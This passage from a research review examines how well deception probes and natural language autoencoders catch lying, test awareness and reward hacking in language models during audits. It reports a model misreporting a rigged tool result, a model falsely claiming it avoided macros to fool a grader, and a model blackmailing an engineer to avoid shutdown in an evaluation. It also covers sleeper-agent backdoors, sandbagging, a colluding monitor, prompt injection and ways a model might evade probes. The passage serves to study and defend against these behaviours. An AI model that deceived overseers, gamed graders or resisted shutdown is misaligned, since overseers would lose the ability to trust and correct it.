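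The study also shows that a false-alarm rate measured on everyday responses can be misleading. Al Zami and colleagues set the knowledge direction's threshold to flag 1% of everyday responses. At that threshold, the direction flagged 23% of the honest answers in the lie datasets and caught only 34% of the lies. For the probe trained on instructions, the false-alarm rate rose only to 3%. An auditor who copies a threshold from everyday conversations therefore can't assume that the recall or the false-alarm rate will be the same in the audit.

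### The results side by side

The table collects the main results. The metrics and false-alarm rates differ, so many of the values can't be compared directly.

| Study | Model | Kind of deception | Metric | Value | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | Role-play scenarios | Recall, threshold from pooled tokens | 96% | February 2025 |
| Cooney and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | Role-play scenarios | Recall, 1% false alarms on everyday responses | 73.2% | June 2026 |
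| Natarajan and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B | Ten datasets | Mean AUROC | Original probe 0.689; best single probe 0.721; best match known 0.797 | February 2026 |
| Cooney and colleagues | Qwen 3.5 and 3.6 27B | Lies on instruction | Median balanced accuracy | Apollo probe 0.85; follow-up probe 0.81; unrelated questions 0.85 | June 2026 |
| Cooney and colleagues | 13 organisms based on the same models | Lies instilled by training | Median balanced accuracy | Apollo probe 0.52; follow-up probe 0.65; unrelated questions 0.50; judge 0.82 | June 2026 |
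| *Telling FIBS* | Eight organisms based on Qwen 3.6 27B | Denials of a hidden goal | Median recall, 2% false alarms on honest denials | 40% (range 5% to 94%) | October 2026 |
| Goyal and colleagues | Four models, 24B to 72B | Same type as in training; new types | Mean AUROC | 0.99; 0.67 | November 2026 |
| Al Zami and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | Five types of lie | Recall, 1% false alarms on honest answers in each set | Persona direction 47%; instruction-trained probe 32%; knowledge direction 21% | November 2026 |
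| Al Zami and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | Denials of hazardous knowledge | AUROC of instruction-trained probe | 0.109 at layer 20; 0.936 at layer 40 | November 2026 |
| Al Zami and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | Denials of hazardous knowledge | Recall at layer 40, 1% false alarms on everyday responses | 0 of 139 lies | November 2026 |

Averaging these rows wouldn't give an auditor a typical miss rate, because the researchers didn't choose lies in proportion to how often real models tell them. For the coding agent, the most relevant rows are probably those for lies instilled by training, since nobody instructs the agent to misreport its tests. But the model organisms in those rows lie about themselves in conversation, and none of these studies tests a model that learned in training to lie about its work, as the agent does.

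All of these are miss rates on test sets where researchers had already labelled the lies, and some of the labels are open to doubt. Nobody appears to have measured how often real audits end in a false clearance. To do so, someone would have to follow cleared models into use and find out which ones went on to deceive people, including those whose deception has gone unnoticed.

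## How far can the published miss rates be trusted?

A published miss rate can mislead even if the researchers counted every alarm correctly. A probe may have done well by relying on cues in the test's wording that real cases don't contain. Researchers may also have labelled some honest mistakes as lies, and a probe that correctly didn't flag them will appear to have missed lies.

### Clues in the text

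An activation reflects the text the model has read so far. If every deceptive example in a test contains an instruction to deceive, a probe can separate deceptive examples from honest ones by detecting the instruction, and readers can't tell this from its score.

*Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, a 2026 workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, measured how much probes depend on such clues. The researchers tested probes for sandbagging, bias and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), then filtered out text that revealed the behaviour, such as the model's written reasoning or its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). The probes' AUROC fell by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting.

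They also trained model organisms that showed the behaviour without putting it into words. On these, the AUROC for bias was 0.58, compared with 0.74 in the unfiltered test, and for sandbagging it was 0.51, which is close to chance, compared with 0.89. The extra training may explain part of this gap, since it could have changed how the organisms represent the behaviour, so the filtering results are cleaner evidence that the probes relied on the text.

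*The Illusion of Intent* reports an even larger drop for probes that detect malicious requests to agents. Removing the most telling words cut AUROC from 1.0 to below 0.10. Random guessing would give 0.5, so the remaining text must have pushed the scores in the wrong direction. Training on pairs of harmless and malicious prompts with the same vocabulary helped in a small pilot.

Probes for evaluation awareness have a similar weakness. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* found that they respond mostly to the structured format of typical benchmarks and fail on free-form prompts. If an auditor uses such a probe to check whether the coding agent recognised the audit, the probe could raise a false alarm on a formatted bug report and fail to detect recognition on a realistic one.

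Clues in the text can't explain every good result, though. In one test in *Telling FIBS*, two organisms denied having a hidden goal that only one of them had. The researchers left out the written reasoning so that the transcripts had the same structure, which left no clues for a monitor that reads only text. The probe flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials. The two organisms had different training, however, so the probe might have detected a difference other than honesty.

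### Obedience mistaken for honesty

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, September 2026) tested eight published probes on role-play. Three models answered factual questions twice, once as a helpful assistant and once as a character who rejects the facts, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician or a party member from Orwell's *1984*, which produced 8,916 responses. The researchers counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model says as an ordinary assistant.

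Most of the probes did well at first, with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94. But every false answer followed a prompt to play a character and every true one followed the assistant prompt, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. The researchers therefore placed both answers after the character's prompt. They also built three tests that set truth against another property:

- **Likelihood:** earlier examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, so a wrong answer becomes the more probable continuation.
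- **Persona belief:** the prompt describes a character who privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, but doesn't say whether the character will admit it.
- **Compliance:** the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", breaks the formatting rule, while the wrong answer, "[11]", follows it.

The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. The Apollo and follow-up probes are von Klinski and colleagues' versions of the two designs that Cooney and colleagues compared.

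| Probe | Separate prompts | Same character prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Follow-up probe | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Probe trained on true and false answers to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| New probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the compliance test, all but one of the older probes usually ranked the obedient wrong answer as more honest than the disobedient right one. The exception scored 0.96 on that test but ranked answers completely backwards on the persona test.

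Researchers disagree about what deception probes detect. Natarajan and colleagues argue that a probe trained on contrasting instructions detects intent to deceive, because changing the instructions affected its performance far more than changing the factual statements did. But changing the instructions also changes what counts as obeying, and the Apollo probe's score of 0.17 suggests it partly tracks obedience. An agent that lies because its training rewarded a certain kind of report may not be disobeying any instruction.

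The new probe's training data included questions where the system prompt demanded a wrong answer. The researchers inserted both the right and the wrong answer and labelled each by whether it was true, so whether an answer obeyed the prompt no longer predicted its label. They designed the training data to remove the confusions that the three tests check for, so the perfect scores on those tests are unsurprising and less informative than the 0.98 on characters.

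Other confusions probably remain. On Gemma 4 31B, the follow-up probe did almost perfectly on all three tests but scored only 0.17 when both answers followed the character's prompt. That setup is also harsher than most real use, because it inserts true answers that the model would rarely give in character.

### Exposure and commitment

A monitor can also detect an agent's situation instead of what the agent is about to do. Sinha (2026), in *Exposure Is Not Commitment*, studied this using prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an agent reads. In one case, a user asks when their next yoga class is, and a calendar entry tells the agent to send an email first. In the paper's title, exposure means the agent has read the planted instruction, and commitment means it goes on to make the unsafe tool call.

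The main test had 280 cases with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Of these, 40 had no attack, 99 had an agent that read the planted instruction but did nothing unsafe, and 141 had an agent that made an unsafe call. Sinha first trained a probe in the usual way, to separate the unsafe cases from all the others. It flagged all 141 unsafe cases before the agent acted, but it also flagged all 99 cases in which the agent read the planted instruction and stayed safe, along with 18 of the 40 without an attack. The probe separated cases with an attack from cases without one perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00. Its AUROC was 0.67 for predicting whether an agent that had read the planted instruction would make the unsafe call.

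If the safe training examples include cases without an attack, a probe can use signs of an attack to help separate safe from unsafe. To prevent this, Sinha trained only on cases exposed to an attack, where detecting it no longer helps. The score for the same kind of probe then rose from 0.67 to 0.76, and a probe fitted by logistic regression reached 0.85. Only the rise to 0.76 is clearly due to the new training cases, because the further gain came with a change of method. When no user task appeared in both the training and test data, the two scores were 0.75 and 0.80.

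The improved probe didn't need privileged access to the model's state. A classifier that used only the words and word pairs in the visible text scored 0.86, or 0.78 with the tasks kept separate. The model scored only 0.62 when asked to forecast whether it would comply.

Training on mixed cases had different effects in other models. In Mistral 7B, it produced a probe that predicted commitment fairly well (AUROC 0.84) but tended to rank unexposed cases above exposed ones (0.28). In OLMo 2 7B, the probe detected both commitment and exposure. Training on exposed cases alone worked in all three models, with AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.91. These results come from small models on a single benchmark, and the attackers didn't try to evade the monitor.

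In the coding agent example, such a probe could mislead an auditor. Suppose tests fail in 30 of the 1,000 bug reports, and the agent admits 20 of the failures and lies about the other 10. A probe that detects only failed tests, not dishonesty, would flag all 30. It would have 100% recall and a false-alarm rate of 2% (20 of 990 honest reports). But it would miss a false claim about a test that the agent never ran. The auditor could discover the problem by measuring false alarms separately on the 20 honest admissions.

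### When is a false statement a lie?

Researchers also disagree about which statements a good probe should flag. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested two of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' deception probes on statements that they regard as honest, including sarcasm, the claims of a "medieval peasant", and deceptive lines that the model only recited or translated. The probes often flagged these statements, and the researchers counted this as an error. But in von Klinski and colleagues' test, a probe is supposed to flag a medieval physician's false claims, so flagging a medieval character could count as a mistake in one study and a success in the other.

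Smith and colleagues argue that such labels depend on what the model believes. A false statement is a lie only if the model believes otherwise at the time. It may instead be a mistake, for example when a model answers a question about an event after its training data ended. Researchers usually try to establish what the model believes by asking it the question without pressure to lie, and they assume that the belief carries over to the conversation they want to label.

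That assumption can fail because a prompt can change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by Alibaba, they found it very difficult to make Gemini stop claiming to be Qwen. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. They conclude that the first prompt changed Gemini's belief about its identity, so its claim to be Qwen was not a lie.

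In other tests, the model may treat the scenario as fiction. When asked who would write prompts like those in MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie, Gemini 2.5 Pro often answered that an AI safety researcher would. In the insider-trading scenario used to test many deception probes, the model is told to play a trading bot called Alpha. A model that conceals a trade there may treat the concealment as role-play in which nobody is really deceived.

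Researchers can't reliably label test cases by asking the model within the same conversation whether it lied, because a model that is keeping up a lie will lie again. They would need a lie detector to label the cases, so test sets contain only lies that some method can already expose.

A researcher might instead infer the model's belief from its behaviour, as people do with animals. If a dog wants food, it searches where it believes the food is. But inferring the belief from the search requires knowing what the dog wants. Nobody knows as confidently what a language model wants, if it wants anything, so several combinations of goals and beliefs can fit the same behaviour. Training a chosen belief into the model doesn't avoid the problem, because the researcher still has to check whether the model acquired it.

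The problem is smaller when the conversation contains the truth. *Telling FIBS* assumes that a model believes what its context clearly shows, such as the result of a tool it has just used. Its training examples are false and honest statements that can be checked against the context, and Claude Fable 5 estimated in a review that about 0.7% of the labels were wrong. The coding agent's false reports can be checked in this way if the test log is in its context, but denials of a hidden goal cannot.

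### Checking the beliefs and the labels

Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of openly available model organisms and concluded that none had strong enough evidence of belief to support confident claims about lie detectors. For three of the families, the developers had checked only that the models misbehaved as intended. The developers of one wrote that their models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging".

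The best evidence was for models trained to assume that the user is a man or a woman and to deny knowing it. A model that holds this belief should use it in new situations, such as translating a sentence into a language where verb endings depend on the speaker's gender. But on Cooney and colleagues' own questions, the older model trained to believe that the user is a woman still assumed the user was a man 23% of the time. Their new models acted on the intended gender in 60% and 78% of cases. Even a model that fully held the belief wouldn't reach 100%, because some questions can be answered well without it.

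Many earlier model organisms are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, whose reports about itself are unreliable. The ordinary version claimed to have hidden behaviours that nobody had trained into it on 17.5 to 20% of the relevant questions, compared with at most 2.5% for two Qwen models. One Llama organism with a real hidden objective had been trained to exploit flaws in its reward system. It denied this training and falsely claimed to have a secret objective to take over the world. If a model can't report its own objective, a probe may be correct not to flag its denials.

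Cooney and colleagues also checked the labels of one dataset in Liars' Bench, the public collection of lies and honest answers. The dataset contains answers to hazardous multiple-choice questions. A wrong answer under pressure counts as a lie if the same model answers correctly in neutral conditions. The researchers asked a model trained not to refuse such questions whether it agreed with the official answers. Its responses contradicted 34% of the labels on samples marked as lying and 13% on those marked as honest. Some of this disagreement may come from the source of the questions, because the researchers suspect that about a third of its answer key is wrong or ambiguous. The checking model can also make mistakes, and the researchers don't know how much the label errors affect published results.

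A simple calculation gives a sense of the possible effect. Let $e_L$ and $e_H$ be the shares of wrong labels among the supposed lies and honest answers. If each mislabelled case really belongs to the other class and scores like a typical member of it, a detector with a true AUROC of $A$ will appear to have

$$A' = 0.5 + (A - 0.5)(1 - e_L - e_H).$$

If all the disputed labels were wrong, a perfect detector would have a measured AUROC of only 0.77. It would appear to catch only 66% of the lies and to flag 13% of the honest answers. But wrong labels can't explain a score near 0.5. Goyal and colleagues' probe scored 0.49 on this kind of question in Llama, and correcting it with the same formula gives 0.48.

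The DeceptionBench dataset has a different fault. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues found that 18% of its scenario prompts lacked the information needed to decide whether an answer was deceptive, though its creators report that human reviewers agreed with 97.1% of its automated judgements.

It can be hard to tell whether a label is right, as the model organism that deliberately fails at maths shows. When given Cooney and colleagues' new maths problems, it wrote about underperforming 94% of the time, which suggests that it knows what it is doing. Yet the probes in *Telling FIBS* caught only 5% of its denials. The researchers suspect that, when merely asked about the behaviour, the model doesn't believe it behaves that way. When they included an example of the behaviour in the conversation, the probes' AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93.

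The probe flagged few of these denials as lies, but the model's written reasoning suggests that they were, because the researchers kept only denials that a monitor had flagged as lies after reading that reasoning. However, Cooney and colleagues, who built the model organism, trained it on such reasoning and warn that it may not reflect the model's internal computation. The probe missed nearly all the lies if the reasoning is accurate, but many of these denials may not have been lies if it isn't.

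### Does an auditor need to know what the model believes?

An auditor who wants to prevent harm could avoid this dispute by labelling cases according to what the model does. Cooney and colleagues argue for this when lie detectors are one auditing tool among several and only need to help catch misbehaviour. The auditor of the coding agent can compare each report with the test log and measure how many of the false reports the probe flags, regardless of what the agent believed when it wrote them.

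This approach changes what counts as a miss. The "Fanatic" in Haralambiev's experiment justified its hostility to itself and may not have been lying, but its answers were still harmful, so an auditor would count them as misses if the probe didn't flag them. The Bird Labs organism, which behaves normally with free users, raises the same issue. The probe caught 94% of its denials to business customers but only 2% of its denials to free users. *Telling FIBS* suggests that the version free users talk to may "believe" it has no hidden goal, but an auditor who cleared the model after testing only a free account would still have made a serious mistake.

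The argument fails when there is no record of what the model did. A wrong answer to a maths problem is sandbagging only if the model could have solved the problem and held back. A model's denial that it has a hidden goal is false only if it has one, and outside an experiment the auditor doesn't know whether it does.

A probe's recall on reflexive false reports may be weak evidence of its recall on models that behave well during tests in order to misbehave later, because the two kinds of deception could work differently inside the model. Smith and colleagues point out that developers can measure ordinary misleading behaviour, such as flattery, and train it away without knowing what the model believes. A strategically deceptive model might undermine those measurements. The auditor would then have no bad behaviour to label and would have to rely on evidence of what the model knows and intends.

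Evidence about beliefs could also help an auditor predict what the model will do next. Cooney and colleagues note that a single dangerous action may be a mistake that is unlikely to recur. If the model had a harmful goal, the auditor would have more reason to expect further harm.

### Which figures are too high or too low

The recall figures for lies that models tell on instruction, such as the corrected 73% for role-play scenarios, probably overstate recall for other lies, because the instruction is part of the text the model reads and the Apollo probe learned from contrasting instructions. A figure is also likely to be too optimistic if the safe cases lack the circumstances in which the behaviour occurs, for example if an auditor compares false test reports only with reports of passing tests. The way the researchers selected the lies also inflates the judge's balanced accuracy of 0.82 on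 trained organisms.

Some low scores probably understate the probes' ability. Wrong labels may hide part of it on the hazardous multiple-choice questions, although correcting them wouldn't turn a score near 0.5 into a good one. Results on older organisms may count sincere or reflexive denials as lies, and the 5% recall on the organism that fails at maths may be too low for the same reason. Cooney and colleagues' results for trained organisms also understate what newer probes can do, since *Telling FIBS* reports AUROCs between 0.90 and 0.997 on five of eight organisms. But recall was still uneven, so these AUROCs don't justify assuming a low miss rate.

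For a model that tries to avoid detection, the published miss rates are more likely to be too low than too high. Cooney and colleagues didn't train their model organisms to evade the probes, and they warn that a capable model might make its lies easy to detect during an evaluation and hide them better afterwards. Nobody yet knows how large the error is, because no test set contains confirmed examples of a model that tries to avoid detection.

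## What do internal signals catch that outputs do not show?

Even a detector that misses most lies can reveal problems that no test of outputs would find. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026), a position paper by a team at the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a model that the team trained to use the word "incidentally" whenever it answers a physics question. When a monitor asks about this goal, the model convincingly denies it unless the question includes a password. The team argues that strategic deception probably requires a strong and consistent internal representation of the concealed truth, which a detector could find. A linear probe also can't collude with the model it monitors, because it has no goals. The team built a language model monitor that did collude. It judged nearly all transcripts accurately but approved dangerous answers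 that it had written itself.

In April 2024, Anthropic reported that simple probes could detect when "sleeper agents" were about to behave dangerously. These models have a backdoor, a hidden trigger that sets off bad behaviour, and had appeared safe in training. The probes didn't provide a way to switch the behaviour off. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues steered 16 backdoored models along a direction built from the same questions as the probes, and this worked no better than steering along random directions. Activations can also stay informative when written reasoning does not. *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* reports that probes kept high recall on models that had learned to cheat while writing innocent-looking reasoning.

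### Turning an activation into text

An auditor who uses a probe has to decide beforehand what to look for. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, instead produce a written description of whatever an activation contains. An NLA consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study.

The verbalizer receives a prompt asking it to describe a vector, with the activation $h$ in place of one token, and writes a few short passages about it. The reconstructor, a copy of the model cut off after the layer that $h$ came from, reads only those passages and tries to rebuild the activation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that the reconstructor's activation at that layer is the state of a model that has just read a description, not the state the researchers want. A final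 learned adjustment converts that activation into the reconstruction $\hat h$.

Training rewards the verbalizer for text that leads to a small error $\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2$, and adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the same error. Researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained,

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2},$$

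where $\bar h$ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. The verbalizer wrote nonsense at first, so the researchers started by training both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at a given point in a text. They acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. The two models could also have developed a private code that only looks like English. To check, the researchers paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

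### What the Opus 4.6 audit found

One case from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 resembles the coding agent's false test reports. A user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, although its instructions were to report results accurately.

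Comparing the model's answer with the tool's output could reveal the misreport, but not the reason for it. The NLA explanations suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and relied on that result. The explanations mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave the answer, so the researchers concluded that it had registered the discrepancy without planning to deceive. They then used attribution graphs, which estimate how much each feature contributes to an output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 had been active before the tool returned its result, and it outweighed the feature for the tool's 92.

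In one example from the audit of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, the model had instructions not to use macros in a script. It used one anyway and added a line stating that it hadn't. The explanations described the line as a trick to mislead whoever graded the task, but the model's written output contained none of this reasoning.

The best-known finding is that a model can recognise a test without saying so. The researchers picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and generated an explanation for each token. They counted a transcript as aware if an AI grader judged that any of the explanations referred to being tested. According to Anthropic's plain-language summary, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), this happened on 16% of tests for destructive actions while coding, although the model never voiced suspicion in those tests. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench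 Verified, a popular coding benchmark, and under 1% in ordinary conversations with Claude.

The measure exceeded 5% on ten of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned being tested, so an auditor who read only the transcripts would have had no reason to doubt that the model was behaving as it would with real users.

### How the researchers checked the explanations

The strongest confirmation came from a different problem, in which early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The explanations suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker early in the text, before any plausible clue. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer left in the original language. They searched for such examples and found them.

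Test awareness leaves no such record, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether their measure changed when the model should have become more or less suspicious. They had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic, for instance by turning an exam question about a chemical compound into a message from someone who had just made the compound in a lab. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several of the differences were within noise. Steering the model towards or away from test awareness also changed the measure as expected.

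These checks don't rule out every other explanation. A realistic prompt looks less like a benchmark, so an NLA that responded only to the format would give similar results. The steering result shows that an NLA can pick up a signal researchers added, but an unsteered model may not have the same signal. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure to compare evaluations, and warn that a figure of 20% doesn't mean the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time.

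Individual explanations are often wrong in their details. For example, the explanations for the rhyming couplet about a rabbit quoted a line about a white jacket that was not in the prompt. When the researchers compared explanations with the text the model had read, broad themes were right more often than specific details, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more likely to be true. However, the researchers found these patterns by checking claims about the text. Claims about what the model is thinking are harder to check and could be wrong more often.

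The verbalizer might also guess the text from the activation and write a plausible commentary on it. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) provides evidence against this, using models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. When three such models read the same text, the same verbalizer gave three different answers, which it couldn't have worked out from the text alone. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used an NLA to describe the difference between the activations of such a model and those of the original, and recovered the secret word for most of the models they tested.

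Activations can contain information that a model fails to use when asked for it. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on hidden attributes, such as the native language of someone who wrote an essay in English. The model was usually more accurate when it read NLA explanations of four to eight activations than when it read the essay itself. This held for almost all of the 32 phrasings of the question.

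An explanation can be good enough to rebuild an activation without describing it well. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an earlier system by Chalnev whose explanations were enough to pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. But linear probes classified the same activations better than the explanations did. An auditor who already knows what to look for may therefore do better with a probe, while a natural language autoencoder is more useful for finding something nobody thought to look for.

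### Probes for reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning a good score by exploiting flaws in how a task is graded. The coding agent would be doing this if it wrote code that recognised the project's tests and returned the expected answers without fixing the bug. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (September 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, examined three leading open-weight models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) on three agent benchmarks. It found reward hacking in 50 to 96% of attempts, depending on the model and benchmark. The paper's examples include copying a remembered solution and reasoning about hidden tests, so these figures don't refer only to sabotage or lying.

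Goodfire found a direction for reward hacking by contrasting average activations on simple, artificial code samples. To see what the direction represented, the researchers looked for the ordinary internet text that activated it most strongly. One passage described computer makers who design machines to do well on speed tests without making them fast in normal use. The passage contains none of the code used to find the direction, which suggests that the direction tracks the general idea of gaming a measure.

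According to Goodfire, its probes catch hacks that monitors reading the written reasoning miss, and they work well outside their training data. Goodfire also sells a product for language models, Silico, and has a commercial interest in showing that internal methods work. The probes could catch some hacks that another monitor misses and still miss many others, so an auditor would want their recall and false-alarm rate on the agent's own tasks. The high rate of hacking also makes correct alarms less impressive. On a benchmark where 96% of attempts involve hacking, about 96% of randomly raised alarms would be correct.

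Companies already use probes in live products to screen for dangerous requests from users. *ai safety at the frontier paper highlights of january 2026* describes such systems at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and notes that neither addresses misbehaviour by the model itself.

### Knowledge that survives unlearning

Developers sometimes try to remove hazardous knowledge from a model through further training, known as unlearning. They usually judge success by the model's score on questions about the hazardous topic, and may conclude that the knowledge is gone if the score falls to the level of guessing. In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap reported that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

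Researchers tested unlearned models on WMDP-cyber, a set of multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives the main figures in *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026). Some models scored close to 25% when they had to choose A, B, C or D, which is what guessing would achieve. The researchers then ignored the letters and compared the probability each model assigned to the full text of each answer. Of 23 unlearned models, 14 still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

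The usual test would therefore have produced a false clearance. The comparison that revealed the error also used the model's outputs, although it required access to probabilities that ordinary users may not see. In this case, a better output test could have caught the error, and the internal evidence mainly helped explain what had happened. In some models, text about cybersecurity seemed to disrupt the model's computation, much as a backdoor trigger would. In others, the answer seemed to form partway through the layers before later layers suppressed it. When the researchers intervened inside several of the models, correct answers ranked first again, which would be hard to explain if unlearning had erased the knowledge.

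The other nine models didn't pass this test for hidden knowledge, but they may still have that knowledge, stored or suppressed in a way that comparing answers doesn't reveal.

A second experiment from the same work measured how much internal evidence helps an AI auditor find hidden behaviours. Claude Opus 5.5 examined 58 models with a hidden behaviour three times each, under three conditions. It was right in 40% of audits when it could see only outputs, 凤凰网 reports. This rose to 61% when it could also steer the model along the main changes made by fine-tuning, and to 75% when it could read neurons as well. One model would talk about Israeli food only once the year was 2027. None of the audit's prompts mentioned that year, so the behaviour never appeared in the outputs, but the auditor with neuron readings identified it all three times.

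The auditor found the behaviour without creating the conditions for it, which is one of the clearest benefits of internal evidence. But even the best-equipped auditor was wrong in a quarter of cases. If all of those wrong audits had ended in a clearance, the likelihood ratio would be at least 0.25, above the maximum of 0.19 in Kaur's example.

### How much does a probe add?

Adding a probe to a monitor that reads the text helps only if the probe catches false reports that the monitor misses, just as a second probe must catch some that the first misses.

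Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim, in *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts*, proposed measuring how much a deception probe helps a monitor. They compared a monitor that could see the probe's scores for each token with one that could not, and called the difference in performance the black-to-white boost. They described the boosts from deception probes available in July 2025 as "weak but encouraging".

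*Telling FIBS* gives more recent figures, although it compares probes with text monitors instead of combining them. In its tests on agents secretly pursuing a harmful side task, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, only slightly above the strongest text monitor's 0.977. The difference was much larger at a strict threshold that allowed 1% false alarms, where the best probe on a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than a monitor based on Kimi K3.

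The text monitors were given the agents' actions but not their reasoning, so the advantage over a monitor given both might be smaller. Shone and Dunlap also set the thresholds using the test data, which makes the recall figures less certain for new data. They describe earlier comparisons as mixed and cite one study in which internal methods failed to help an AI auditor. The gain in their experiment therefore may not extend to other tools or hidden behaviours.

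### Why an alarm is worth more than silence

An alarm from a detector can be much stronger evidence than a clearance from the same detector. *Telling FIBS* reports a median recall of 40% and a median false-alarm rate of 2% for single lies. If an audit of whole models had the same rates, and a model had a 5% chance of being unsafe before the audit, an alarm would raise that chance to 51%, while a clearance would lower it only to 3.1%.

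Low coverage weakens the evidence from both alarms and clearances, but an alarm remains useful. If only half of unsafe models produced a signal, and the detector caught 40% of those, an alarm would still raise the probability that a model is unsafe from 5% to 36%. A clearance would lower it only to 4.1%. An auditor can therefore act on an alarm without knowing the detector's coverage, but can't judge how much a clearance lowers the risk without knowing it.

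The auditor needs to know the false-alarm rate in realistic conditions. Al Zami and colleagues' knowledge direction had a false-alarm rate of 23% on honest answers in the lie datasets. At that rate, instead of 2%, an alarm would raise the risk only to 8.4%. Inspecting the flagged cases also helps. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their measure of test awareness on 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work, it flagged two, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

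Even an alarm with a low false-alarm rate is usually a reason to investigate rather than proof of a problem. Researchers used the explanations to decide where to look for the cause of the unexpected Russian answers, and the faulty training examples confirmed it. Lindsey says Anthropic increasingly needs this kind of investigation, because understanding an incident often requires knowing what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

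The same NLA study contains two clear examples of misleading negative results. In one evaluation, Opus 4.6 could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. The model sometimes wrote that it suspected a test, but the NLA measure detected this awareness less often than the model expressed it in writing. The 50 random tokens usually fell outside the short passage where the model stated its suspicion, and even the explanations for tokens right beside that passage didn't mention the suspicion.

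The other example is a game in which an AI auditor had to discover why a deliberately misaligned version of Claude Haiku 3.5 behaved oddly, for instance by putting chocolate in every recipe. Its hidden motive was to do whatever it believed an automated grader would reward. Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, auditors with an NLA found the motive in 12 to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for auditors with other tools. These results came from an NLA that read a layer just before the middle of the model. Text from NLAs trained on a later layer often mentioned individual habits but never the motive behind them.

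An auditor who had read only the later layer could have concluded that the habits had no common cause. For the coding agent, the absence of misreporting from the NLA's explanations is little evidence of honest reporting until the auditor has confirmed that the same NLA, at the same layer and tokens, produces explanations that mention misreporting when the agent writes a report known to be false.

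## What does changing a model's activations during an audit reveal?

An auditor who only reads activations learns about the computation behind the answers the model gave. Changing the activations while the model runs can also show how small a change turns a safe answer into a harmful one. The auditor can also weaken the internal signs that the model recognises a test and see whether it behaves worse.

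### Controls for an intervention

Any large enough change to the activations will alter a model's behaviour, so a bad answer after an intervention may only show that the auditor disrupted the model. To check for this, the auditor can push the activations equally far in random directions. If those pushes also produce bad answers, the effect isn't specific to the chosen direction. The auditor can also apply the same intervention to a comparison model, such as an earlier version they understand, to see how much change to expect from an ordinary model.

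The auditor also has to check that steering hasn't damaged the model's general ability. Suppose the coding agent normally fails 30 tests and admits all of them, but under steering it fails 300 and hides six. Steering may have made the agent worse at fixing bugs without making it less honest, because an agent that hides 2% of its failures with or without steering would still have a 55% chance of admitting all 30.

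Random directions are a weaker control than they seem. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) studied a direction that makes the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model less sycophantic. The cosines between this direction and 320 random ones had a standard deviation of only 0.014. A larger effect than the random directions produce therefore shows only that the chosen direction does more than directions nearly perpendicular to it.

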